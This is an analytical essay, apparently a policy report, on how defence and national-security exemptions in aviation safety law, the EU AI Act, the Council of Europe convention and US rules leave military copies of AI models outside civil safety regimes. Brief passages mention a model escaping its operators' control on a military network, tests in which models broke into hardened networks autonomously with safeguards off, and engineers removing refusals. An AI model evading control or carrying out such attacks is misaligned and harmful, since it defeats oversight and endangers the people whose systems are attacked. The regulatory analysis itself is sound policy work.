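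The Ministry of Defence had a procedure that should have caught the danger. Since 2002 its regulations had required a safety case for each type of aircraft, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the aircraft is safe for its intended use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work on the Nimrod's safety case. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the duct, and did not tell the ministry how much work remained. The ministry's project team then rated the risk of a fire there as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

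Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident. Everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Meanwhile, the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and senior officers shifted their attention from airworthiness to budgets.

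In his review, Haddon-Cave rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety", and blamed structure, culture and procedure instead. He did not regard these failings as peculiar to the military. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil and gas industry, Haddon-Cave (2013) listed 12 parallels between the case and the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. His review also compared the case with the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, a commercial plant subject to civil safety law, which shows that an organisation can make the same mistakes under a civil regulator.

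### The regulator that followed

Haddon-Cave recommended a single airworthiness regulator, independent of the people who buy, fly and maintain military aircraft. The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority on 1 April 2010. It writes the rules, audits compliance and can order urgent action on an aircraft type. Its first head was an air marshal who reported to the ministry's most senior civil servant. Engineers could contact the authority without going through their own commanders.

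The ministry was less willing to protect the authority's budget. Haddon-Cave wanted its money and staff ring-fenced, but the defence secretary agreed only "in principle" and left the authority to seek resources through the normal planning process. In 2012 the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* recorded that the authority had never been fully staffed. The panel also found that the officers the authority regulated understood and accepted its independence.

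The Military Aviation Authority has been fairly frank about what it finds. In its *Defence Air Safety Annual Report*, which covers the months to March 2015, its director could give only "Limited Assurance" that defence flying was safe. The authority is now part of the Defence Safety Authority (DSA), which also regulates the armed forces' ships, vehicles, nuclear work and explosives, and investigates their accidents. The *DSA annual assurance report April 2023 to March 2024* (2024) noted a decline in two defence organisations and suggested that a lack of resources might be partly responsible.

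The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA annual assurance report April 2025 to March 2026* says that safety-related fatalities remained lower than in previous years, but warns against complacency. Better regulation may have helped, but the fall in deaths is weak evidence for the new system because Britain's armed forces have also shrunk since 2010 and left Afghanistan.

### Why accident rates settle little

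Airlines had 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights, according to ATC News' *IATA Releases 2025 Safety Report* (2026). The US Army, which measures accidents per hour flown, had about 1.9 of the most serious kind per 100,000 flight hours in its 2024 financial year. If an average airline flight lasts two and a half hours, airlines had about 0.05 accidents per 100,000 hours, so the Army's rate was more than 30 times as high.

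The exemption explains very little of that gap. Army crews mostly fly helicopters, often close to the ground or at night, and deliberately practise dangerous manoeuvres. Airliners fly between well-equipped airports and spend most of their time at cruising altitude. The two counts also use different definitions of an accident.

A fairer test would compare similar work, such as military and civil transport flights over the same routes, or the same armed force before and after a change in its rules. The naval radiation figures come closer because both industries run water-cooled reactors and measure doses in the same unit, but the work still differs.

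### What separated the good cases from the bad

The table lists three conditions that might explain why the cases turned out so differently. People study these cases because they are extreme, so they may not be typical of exempt activity.

| Case | Who judged safety | Who faced the main danger | Outside scrutiny at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval reactors | A central office, separate from the ships' commanders | Crews and other programme workers | Limited until about 1990 | No damage to fuel in the training reactors, by 1991 |
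| Weapons complex before 1988 | The department that ran production | Workers and neighbours | Critical reports, but little power to act on them | Contaminated groundwater at eight of nine sites |
| Nimrod XV230 | The aircraft's project team, with its contractors | Aircrew | A paid adviser who did not read the reports | 14 deaths |

The cases moderately support having an independent regulator inside the military. Both failures happened where the people responsible for output or cost also judged safety, and Haddon-Cave made independence one of his four main principles. But Naval Reactors has the best record of the three and still approves its own designs. Like the British Military Aviation Authority, it is separate from the commanders who need the equipment that day, and this may matter more than formally separating the designer from the regulator. The Authority's results are not yet clear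 enough to confirm that.

It is less certain that armed forces take more care when they are the ones in danger. The naval programme fits this idea well, since its reactor work was much better than its handling of chemical waste. The weapons complex fits it partly, because much of the contamination threatened neighbours, though workers faced risks too. Nimrod counts against it, because the 14 people on board had the most to lose but did not set the maintenance budget or write the safety case. Haddon-Cave described control over decisions and money moving from people who knew the aircraft directly to people in "warm offices back home". Danger to a force's own members seems to make it more careful only when the people who share that danger, or who answer for it personally, also control the money and the design.

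The evidence for outside investigation is strongest on finding faults. GAO documented the contamination, and Haddon-Cave exposed faults in a safety case that three organisations had let through. The civil investigation of the 2025 collision near Washington found transponder faults that the Army had missed for almost two years. Investigators do not need to be completely separate from the military to do this. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, points out that Haddon-Cave had no statutory powers and worked on ministry premises with some ministry staff. He still criticised senior people and explained what each had done wrong.

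There is less evidence that outside investigation prevents accidents. Most of these inquiries came after the damage, and Naval Reactors built its safety record with little external review. But until GAO checked that record, outsiders had to rely on the programme's own account of it.

The cases also differ in how closely each organisation measured its own hazards. Naval Reactors records every worker's radiation dose and logs even trivial faults, so a worsening trend should show up long before anyone is hurt. Nimrod crews and engineers had lived with fuel leaks since the 1970s and had come to regard them as normal. Comparing the three cases does not isolate the effect of measurement, because the programme that measured most also had the best training and the longest-serving leaders.

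## How AI laws and agreements exclude defence

An air force has to buy or build each additional aircraft, but it can duplicate an AI model by copying a file, and the copy will be identical to the one civilians use. This matters most for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and run inside many products.

Suppose an American company trains one such model and supplies it to three customers in an EU country. A hospital buys a system based on it to rank emergency patients by urgency. The interior ministry licenses it for the police and the domestic intelligence service. The defence ministry copies it onto a classified network, where officers use it to plan operations. All three copies have the same weights (the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves), so they probably share the same faults, but the law treats them quite differently.

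### Article 2(3) of the AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Most of the Act's duties concern AI systems, meaning working products or services, and the strictest apply to uses it classes as high-risk.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, has three parts. The first leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. The second excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone sells them, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The third extends the exclusion to systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU only for those purposes. An example would be a system running in Virginia that produces analysis for a European general staff.

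This exclusion depends on a system's purpose, "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers a private contractor's targeting system but not a chatbot that an army uses to sell surplus trucks. The maker or user does not have to apply for the exclusion and initially decides for itself whether its purpose qualifies, but a regulator or court can disagree later.

Because of the words "in so far" and "exclusively", a single system can be partly inside the act. The act's Recital 24 explains how this works:

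- If a company sells a system for both military and civil purposes, it must comply with the act, but the armed forces may still use the system without following the act's rules for users.
- If the armed forces adopt a system sold for civil use, their military use is exempt, even if they modify the system.
- If someone uses a military system for a civil purpose, even temporarily, the act applies, and whoever uses it that way should make sure it complies.

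The last rule is sensible but hard to follow in practice. Suppose that after an earthquake, an army lends a civil rescue service a system that finds people in drone footage. If that use is high-risk, the system needs technical documentation and a risk assessment, which the army's supplier never had to produce. Recital 24 makes the new user responsible for them, but the rescue service probably knows least about how the system was made and would struggle to produce them quickly.

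Companies can also meet the "exclusively" condition by splitting a product. A firm that sells one surveillance system to both the army and the police must make it comply with the rules. If the firm sells the army a separate version, that version is exempt, even if it differs very little from the police version.

The act clearly covers the hospital's system, because it lists ranking emergency patients as a high-risk use. The supplier will have to test and document the system, and trained staff will have to oversee it. A public hospital will also have to assess the effect on patients' fundamental rights before using it. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, an introductory note on the act, describes this duty for public authorities generally. These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its high-risk rules to December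 2027 and August 2028, and the earlier date applies to uses like this one.

The act does not cover the defence ministry's planning system. Whether it covers the interior ministry's copy is less clear, and depends partly on how the courts interpret national security.

### Does the exclusion cover models?

The exclusion mentions only "AI systems". A model becomes a system only when somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface. The act sets separate duties for companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market. Since August 2025 these companies have had to document their models and give information to businesses that build on them. Companies with the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

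As worded, Article 2(3) does not free a company from those duties, because it excludes only AI systems. Two nearby paragraphs, on scientific research and on testing before release, exclude "AI systems or AI models", so the drafters appear to have left models out of Article 2(3) deliberately.

This reading is almost certainly right for a company that also supplies civil customers. The company in the example put its model on the market when it supplied the hospital, and a later sale to the defence ministry does not undo that. The military copy therefore benefits somewhat from civil regulation, since the company had to evaluate the same weights.

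It is less clear whether the developer of a model built solely for a defence ministry must send documentation to the European Commission. Requiring this would be odd if the software of the weapon that contains the model is exempt. The first part of Article 2(3), on member states' national-security powers, might prevent that result. So might Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets member states withhold information if they consider its disclosure contrary to their essential security interests. However, selling a model to a ministry is still a commercial sale, and EU courts usually read exceptions narrowly. The case is simpler for a ministry that trains its own model and keeps it, because it has not put anything on the market.

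Changes made after the sale weaken the protection that the civil duties give. Defence engineers may train their copy further on secret data and remove the civil version's refusals to help with weapons, after which the company's evaluation would no longer describe how the model on the network behaves. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few ministries would come near that threshold, and one that kept the modified model to itself would probably have no duties anyway.

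### National security in the EU courts

The EU's founding treaty makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". The Court of Justice has repeatedly rejected governments' argument that this puts anything they do for national security outside EU law.

In *Privacy International* (2020), the Court considered a British law that let the government require telephone and internet companies to give intelligence agencies bulk data about customers' communications. Britain argued that the law was outside the scope of EU law. The Court held that EU privacy law applied because private companies were processing the data, whatever the reason for the order. It would not have applied if the agencies had intercepted the data themselves without imposing duties on the companies.

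In *La Quadrature du Net*, decided on the same day, the Court described national security as protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests. That includes preventing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country. Ordinary crime does not qualify, even when it is serious.

The Court took a similar approach to soldiers in 2021, in a case where a former member of Slovenia's army claimed overtime for guard duty. It refused to exclude the armed forces as a whole from EU rules on working time. The rules did not cover military operations or operational training, but they could cover routine duties. This exclusion is much narrower than the one in the Jason ruling, in which the Court held that no part of the Euratom treaty covered military activity.

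A post on Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, argues that the AI Act's exclusion conflicts with this case law and says a future ruling could bring the two into line. The two differ most clearly in how they treat companies. In *Privacy International*, the involvement of private firms brought the activity inside EU law, whereas Article 2(3) exempts such activity "regardless of the type of entity".

The conflict may be less serious than it looks, because the Court was interpreting other laws with differently worded exclusions, and EU lawmakers can generally choose to regulate less than the treaties allow. So the Court is more likely to read Article 2(3) narrowly than to strike it down. It could decide that software for sorting patients in a military hospital, or for running an army payroll, does not serve an exclusively military purpose. The act also leaves data-protection law in place, so a company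 that handles personal data for an intelligence agency may still have duties under that law.

The boundary between national security and policing is less clear. The definition of law enforcement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* page includes "safeguarding against and preventing threats to public security". A police unit tracking a suspected bomber is doing that, but it is also protecting national security as the Court described it. According to Verfassungsblog, the difficulty of separating the two is likely to limit the exclusion in practice and cause legal uncertainty.

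The interior ministry holds one licence for both police and intelligence work, so the company must comply with the act, as it would for any system sold for mixed purposes. The police will have to follow the act's rules for users when they assess evidence or profile suspects, but intelligence officers who use the same software to catch spies will not. If the ministry asked for a separate intelligence version, the company would also have no duties under the act for that version.

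The act covers the copy used by police, but critics still worry about it. *Cop out*, by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, argues that AI may give discriminatory policing "a veneer of technical objectivity", and that correcting bias in the software does not change how the agencies behave. This is partly an argument about whether the civil rules are good enough, and it matters here because a system the act covers is not necessarily safe.

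### The Council of Europe's convention

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a 46-member human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention binds only the states that ratify it and needs five ratifications to come into force. In 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU join the convention (European Commission, 2025).

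Article 3 covers national security and national defence in separate paragraphs. Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human-rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions. A government can still choose to apply the convention to its intelligence service. Matters of national defence are outside the convention, and the defence paragraph does not include a similar understanding about international law or democratic institutions.

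The difference comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, which keeps national defence out of the organisation's work, so the drafters had little choice but to exclude it. The statute contains no such limit on national security, so the negotiators could attach conditions there. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that the treaty's scope makes sense only in the context in which governments negotiated it.

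*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a post on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, calls the national-security paragraph a "blanket exemption" and notes that it applies to private companies as well as state bodies. The criticism is largely fair, because an activity needs only to be "related to" protecting national security, a much looser test than the AI Act's "exclusively". The convention still covers police work against ordinary crime, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), though the report states that it is not an authoritative interpretation.

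The understanding about human rights adds little, because the older European Convention on Human Rights already binds all 46 members and has no exclusion for spies or soldiers. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy. People harmed by the intelligence service's use of the model could therefore bring a case, and people harmed by the armed forces' use of it could do so in some circumstances. But they would have to know that the model was involved, and the court would judge whether their rights had been violated rather than whether anyone had tested the software.

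### American rules for national-security systems

Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The executive branch sets most of the rules for the government's own AI, with separate rules for "national security systems", a term from federal information-security law.

The US definition covers systems used for intelligence, for commanding forces or as part of a weapon. It also covers systems critical to military or intelligence missions, except routine ones for payroll, finance, logistics or personnel. Any system that the government keeps classified also counts, even if it only handles payroll. Copying a model onto a classified network therefore changes its legal position in the United States whatever people use it for, while under the AI Act the purpose would still matter.

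In April 2025 the White House budget office told civilian agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and keep people in charge. The rules exempt AI that is part of a national security system. At the Department of Homeland Security, they would cover a tool for screening visa applicants but not one on the department's classified intelligence network.

The Pentagon has its own rules, parallel to the civilian ones. The 2023 version of the best known, Directive 3000.09, requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive covers weapon systems, so it would have little effect on a model that drafts plans for officers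 to read.

The Biden administration tried to cover such uses in October 2024 with a framework for AI in national security. It prohibited some uses, including removing a human from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required risk assessments for others. President Trump revoked the order behind that framework in January 2025 and told officials to review the policies made under it. Congress has since addressed part of the problem in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which requires the Pentagon to develop a common method for assessing the AI models it uses. This requirement is binding on the department, unlike a policy that the next president can withdraw, but the department will carry out the assessments itself.

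The American government now cites national security as a reason to examine civil AI models more closely. Executive Order 14409 set up a classified government assessment of frontier AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the administration's framework as a de facto licensing system. The government had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covers, whether companies may share models with foreign governments, or whether a model made for the Pentagon gets the same scrutiny as one made for hospitals.

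### State laws and the bills in Congress

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. These laws regulate companies that train very large models, whoever their customers are, so a developer is not exempt simply because it sells to the armed forces.

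California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes two smaller exceptions for the federal government. First, its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so a developer need not plan for the possibility that the US Army will lawfully use its model to kill people. This exclusion does not mention foreign armies, so it does not cover the European defence ministry in the example. Second, if the law strictly conflicts with a federal contract, the contract prevails. If a contract forbids a company to reveal what happens on a classified network, the company probably does not have to report an accident there to California.

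New York legislators amended their RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it close to California's SB 53. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, like SB 53, has no general exclusion for defence suppliers.

The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same approach as California. Developers would publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the largest would hire licensed outside assessors. The definition of catastrophic risk again excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". Companies could redact their public reports to protect national security, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

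The exclusion does not clearly cover a model that escapes its operators on a military network. The bill lists a model evading the control of its developer or user as a catastrophic risk. The Pentagon's decision to run the model would have been lawful, but the escape would hardly be an "activity of the Federal Government". The bill also lists "loss of control" separately among the incidents to report, with no exception for government users. So a company would seem to have a duty to report the escape, if it learned of it and secrecy law allowed the disclosure.

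A federal agency that trained its own model would probably not have to report anything, because the duties fall on entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", a phrase that does not naturally describe an army. The same text would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would make that power the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on those grounds. Since the definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, the secretary could not use the power against the Pentagon's lawful operations.

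*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised version of the bill with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Hashim and colleagues describe no defence exemption in any of the three. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents national security as something that AI threatens.

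A bill that regulates developers and doesn't mention defence covers the company that sells a model to the Pentagon, but usually not what the Pentagon does with it. Testing before internal use, as in the SAFE AI draft, would matter more here than testing before public release, because a company might build a military version that it never releases. Lawmakers may also add an exemption later. Defence committees tend to take an interest in a bill once it looks likely to pass, as they did during the long negotiation over aircraft broadcasts.

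### Declarations on military AI

Recital 24 justifies the EU's exclusion partly by calling public international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for military AI. That law is binding, but it has few rules about AI. The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm, whatever technology they use. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires its parties to check whether each new weapon would be unlawful. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons as a matter of policy. These reviews assess legality, so they would cover reliability only where an unreliable weapon could not be used lawfully. They would often not cover planning software.

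Governments have tried to fill the gap with non-binding declarations. In February 2023 the United States launched a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which more than 50 countries have endorsed. They agree to test military AI throughout its life, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Civil AI laws require much the same practices, but under the declaration each government applies them to itself and reports to nobody. Neither China nor Russia has endorsed the declaration.

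The United States released its declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague, where about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, a similar number supported a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and both the United States and China declined. Support shrank as the commitments became more specific, though the change of government in Washington explains part of the decline.

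The UN General Assembly, like national laws, treats military AI separately from civilian AI. Its first resolution on safe AI, in March 2024, applies only to "the non-military domain". In December 2024 it adopted a separate resolution on military AI, affirming that international law applies throughout a system's life and asking governments for their views. Other resolutions deal with autonomous weapons. These resolutions are recommendations, so they do not legally bind even the countries that vote for them.

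The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have also made their own statements. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two years later. Catherine Thorbecke reported in December 2026 that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

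A person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. For example, an officer who approves a hundred computer-generated targets an hour is involved in every decision but may control few of them. Without an agreed text, neither government can say which standard the other accepted, and nobody can check whether either standard is met.

### What the Paris declaration leaves open

The newest agreement on frontier models, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), does not mention armed forces. The declaration, which the press called the Paris Call, lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. They include France and Britain, which both have nuclear weapons, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

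The declaration does not exclude military models. It refers to "frontier models" in general, and the risks it names include loss of control, which could happen on any network. A government could still plausibly say that it had only civil AI in mind, since the text discusses adoption, innovation and markets. The ambiguity matters little for now because the commitments are voluntary. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. The ambiguity would become a problem if the signatories turned the text into rules without resolving it.

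Some of the wording already favours military copies of a model. Developers promise ways to shut down model operations "within their control", which excludes a copy on a sealed government network. Signatories' promise to publish the findings of their evaluations covers only "non-sensitive" ones.

### Which rules reach each copy

The table shows the legal position of the three copies in the EU country, assuming that the country has ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention and that the convention is in force.

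| Rules | Hospital | Interior ministry | Classified defence network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties on the model's developer (binding) | Apply | Apply | Apply to the model as sold, but probably not to the ministry's changes |
| AI Act duties on the system and its user (binding, but the high-risk duties start later) | Apply | Apply to the supplier and the police, but not to intelligence officers | Do not apply |
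| Council of Europe AI convention (binding on parties) | Applies, with some choice of method if the hospital is private | Applies to ordinary policing; optional for national security | Does not apply |
| European Convention on Human Rights (binding) | Applies | Applies | Applies, with limits on operations abroad |
| California's SB 53 (binding on the developer) | Applies | Applies | Applies, but the developer may not learn of incidents |
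| Paris declaration (voluntary) | Applies | Applies | Unclear |
| Military AI declarations (voluntary) | Do not apply | Mostly do not apply | Apply if the country has endorsed them |

Some regulation therefore still applies to the defence ministry's copy. But the binding rules specific to AI safety apply to the company, and they stop at about the point where the ministry takes over.

Information about faults can therefore reach the armed forces more easily than it leaves them. The company must document its model for businesses that build on it, and it will normally give a large government customer at least as much information. If defence engineers find that the model can be tricked into giving dangerous advice, none of these rules clearly obliges them to warn the company or the hospital that relies on the same weights. A contract could require a warning, and a ministry might give one voluntarily.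 But it might also prefer to keep the flaw secret, because a flaw in a widely used model is useful to an intelligence service.

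## The argument that a defence exclusion would defeat AI safety harmonisation

A hospital and a defence ministry can run the same AI model under very different rules. That fact supports a broader argument against leaving defence out of AI safety agreements. It has four premises:

1. The most capable AI systems have military value.
2. Governments exempt whatever has military value from civil safety rules.
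3. The civil and military copies are the same model, so governments cannot confine the exemption to the military copy.
4. Exempt systems carry hazards that cross borders.

If all four are true, countries that harmonise only their civil rules will fail to cover the AI systems that matter most. Aviation has this problem to a much smaller degree. The Chicago Convention excludes fighter jets but still protects nearly every passenger, because almost all of them fly on civil airliners. The AI systems most worth regulating, however, may be the same ones armed forces want.

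However, two of the premises are ambiguous. A government might exempt a whole system or only its military use. And if the military and civilian copies are identical, the exemption could spread to civilian use, or the civil rules could spread to military use.

### Military value

The best recent evidence that AI models have military value comes from hacking, since armed forces and intelligence agencies routinely break into foreign networks. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The institute had reported the first success against a smaller, weakly defended network only in April.

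Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months building the harder network and expected it to resist for much longer. The newer model's median successful run cost $168. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody defended the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were also off, so the result is a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with the model, but a defence ministry might well negotiate a version without them.

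The institute said its results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach this threshold by devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal, which is much the same ability a military cyber command would want in its own staff.

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June that frontier AI could transform both attack and defence in cyberspace within months. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) added in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, which makes the models especially useful to agencies that attack.

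Companies would struggle to build a leading model that had no military value. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A model that can repair a hospital's software can probably also find flaws in other organisations' software.

Armed forces are paying for these models too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI, Google and xAI won similar contracts that summer.

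The premise is therefore true, but less capable systems also have military value. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that Lavender and Gospel, which the Israeli army used in selecting targets in Gaza, are not general-purpose models. Rules for frontier models would not cover systems like these even if the rules applied to every army in the world.

### What governments exempt

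Governments usually exempt military use, so the premise that they exempt whatever has military value is false if taken literally. Lorries and satellite navigation have military value, but civilians who use them still have to follow civil rules. AI laws mostly exempt military use too, and several American state laws cover developers of frontier models even when they sell to the armed forces.

In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested how far the US government would go to keep military use of AI free of outside limits. The limits were contract terms rather than legal rules.

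Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its timeline on a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. In early March he determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

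Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had issued two designations under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one of them unlawful. She found that the government had wanted to make "a public example" of the company and could give no reason to think it would sabotage its model. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

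ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions, together with the unresolved contract dispute, could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces limits on its product is not the kind of supply-chain risk for which the law allows blacklisting.

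Anthropic said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review, and it pointed to its victory in the other court. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the ruling "completely validates the Department's position" and that the department would never compromise on national security. Judge Lin's ruling in Anthropic's favour was still in effect.

The dispute is good evidence that the American government will try to exclude a major supplier rather than let it restrict lawful military use, but much weaker evidence about safety rules. Anthropic's two prohibitions concerned what the military may do with a model, not whether the model works as intended. Neither side's public statements suggest that the department objected to testing a model or to hearing about its faults. An armed force could reject every limit on use and still want those tests, because its people will depend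 on the model.

The appeals court's reasoning may also lead developers to build separate civil and military models. If built-in restrictions can make a model a supply-chain risk, its developer has a reason to make a military version without them. The decision affects civilian work too. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that did so would be changing its civilian staff's software because of a military purchasing decision.

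### Telling the civil copy from the military one

Political scientists have studied why it matters for arms control whether civil and military technology look alike. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe argue that the prospects for an agreement depend on two properties of the technology.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military use of a technology from civil use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether its military and civil versions develop along different paths, how people deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civil version to military use. If the two uses look alike, a state needs closer inspection to be sure that others are not cheating.

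The other property is *integration*, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civil economy use the technology. It is high when a technology has many uses and each additional unit is cheap. A state that allows inspections of a highly integrated technology risks revealing information about weapons and products that the agreement doesn't cover.

States can usually manage an agreement when military use is hard to distinguish from civilian use or when the technology is widespread, but not when both are true. An agreement would then need closer inspection than any state could safely permit. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". They examined 24 weapons technologies, some in more than one period, and placed five cases there. Only one of the five, biological weapons, produced a treaty, and that treaty has no verification system.

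| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civil use? | Integration | Arms-control result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Fairly easily | High | Agreements that states check through their own intelligence or limited inspections |
| Nuclear technology | With difficulty | Low | Agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Cyber weapons | With difficulty | High | No agreement |
| AI (a forecast) | With difficulty | Becoming high | No agreement expected |

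The same two properties help explain how civil safety regimes keep their military exclusions within limits. Fighters are easy to tell from airliners, so aviation's exclusion causes trouble mainly where the aircraft look the same, as with chartered airliners and police helicopters. Nuclear plants are harder to classify from outside, because the equipment that enriches fuel for a power station can also enrich uranium for a bomb. But there are few such plants, and they are largely separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so governments can let inspectors in without exposing much else.

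An AI model's weights do not show who is using it or why, and the same model may be used to write invoices or plan air strikes. To find out what a ministry uses its copy for, an inspector would have to see the ministry's data and instructions, which the ministry wants to keep secret.

Vaynman and Volpe's forecast is plausible, but AI is not among the technologies they tested. They excluded technologies that only enable or improve other weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. Military and civilian versions of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s, American intelligence struggled to tell Soviet space rockets from nuclear missiles. Later the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened silos and built larger rockets for space, and the United States stopped demanding inspections to distinguish them. Military AI might also become easier to distinguish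 from civilian AI if armed forces train their own models and run them on special hardware.

Arms control also needs more information than a civil safety regime. A state that has agreed not to build a weapon must convince its rivals that it has none. A safety regulator only needs to know whether a model on the civil market meets the rules, and it can ask the developer for test results without learning anything about the armed forces. The dead zone is therefore a strong reason to doubt that states will agree on limits for military AI, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they will harmonise civil rules.

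The exemption could still spread beyond the military if AI developers moved civil projects under defence contracts, much as American reactor companies have moved test projects outside civil licensing. A domestic regulator can check a claimed exemption by asking to see the contract, but foreign regulators usually can't.

An army can also copy a civilian model. If the developer has published the model's weights, the army can download them without signing a contract or telling anyone. The AI Security Institute found that these open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in cyber skills in 2025, and that the gap had narrowed by early 2026. It cautioned that they might not match the jumps that closed models have made since. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap at 6 to 7 months in October. Only rules that apply before release can affect a downloaded copy, and those are civil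 rules.

### Three hazards and who wants to prevent them

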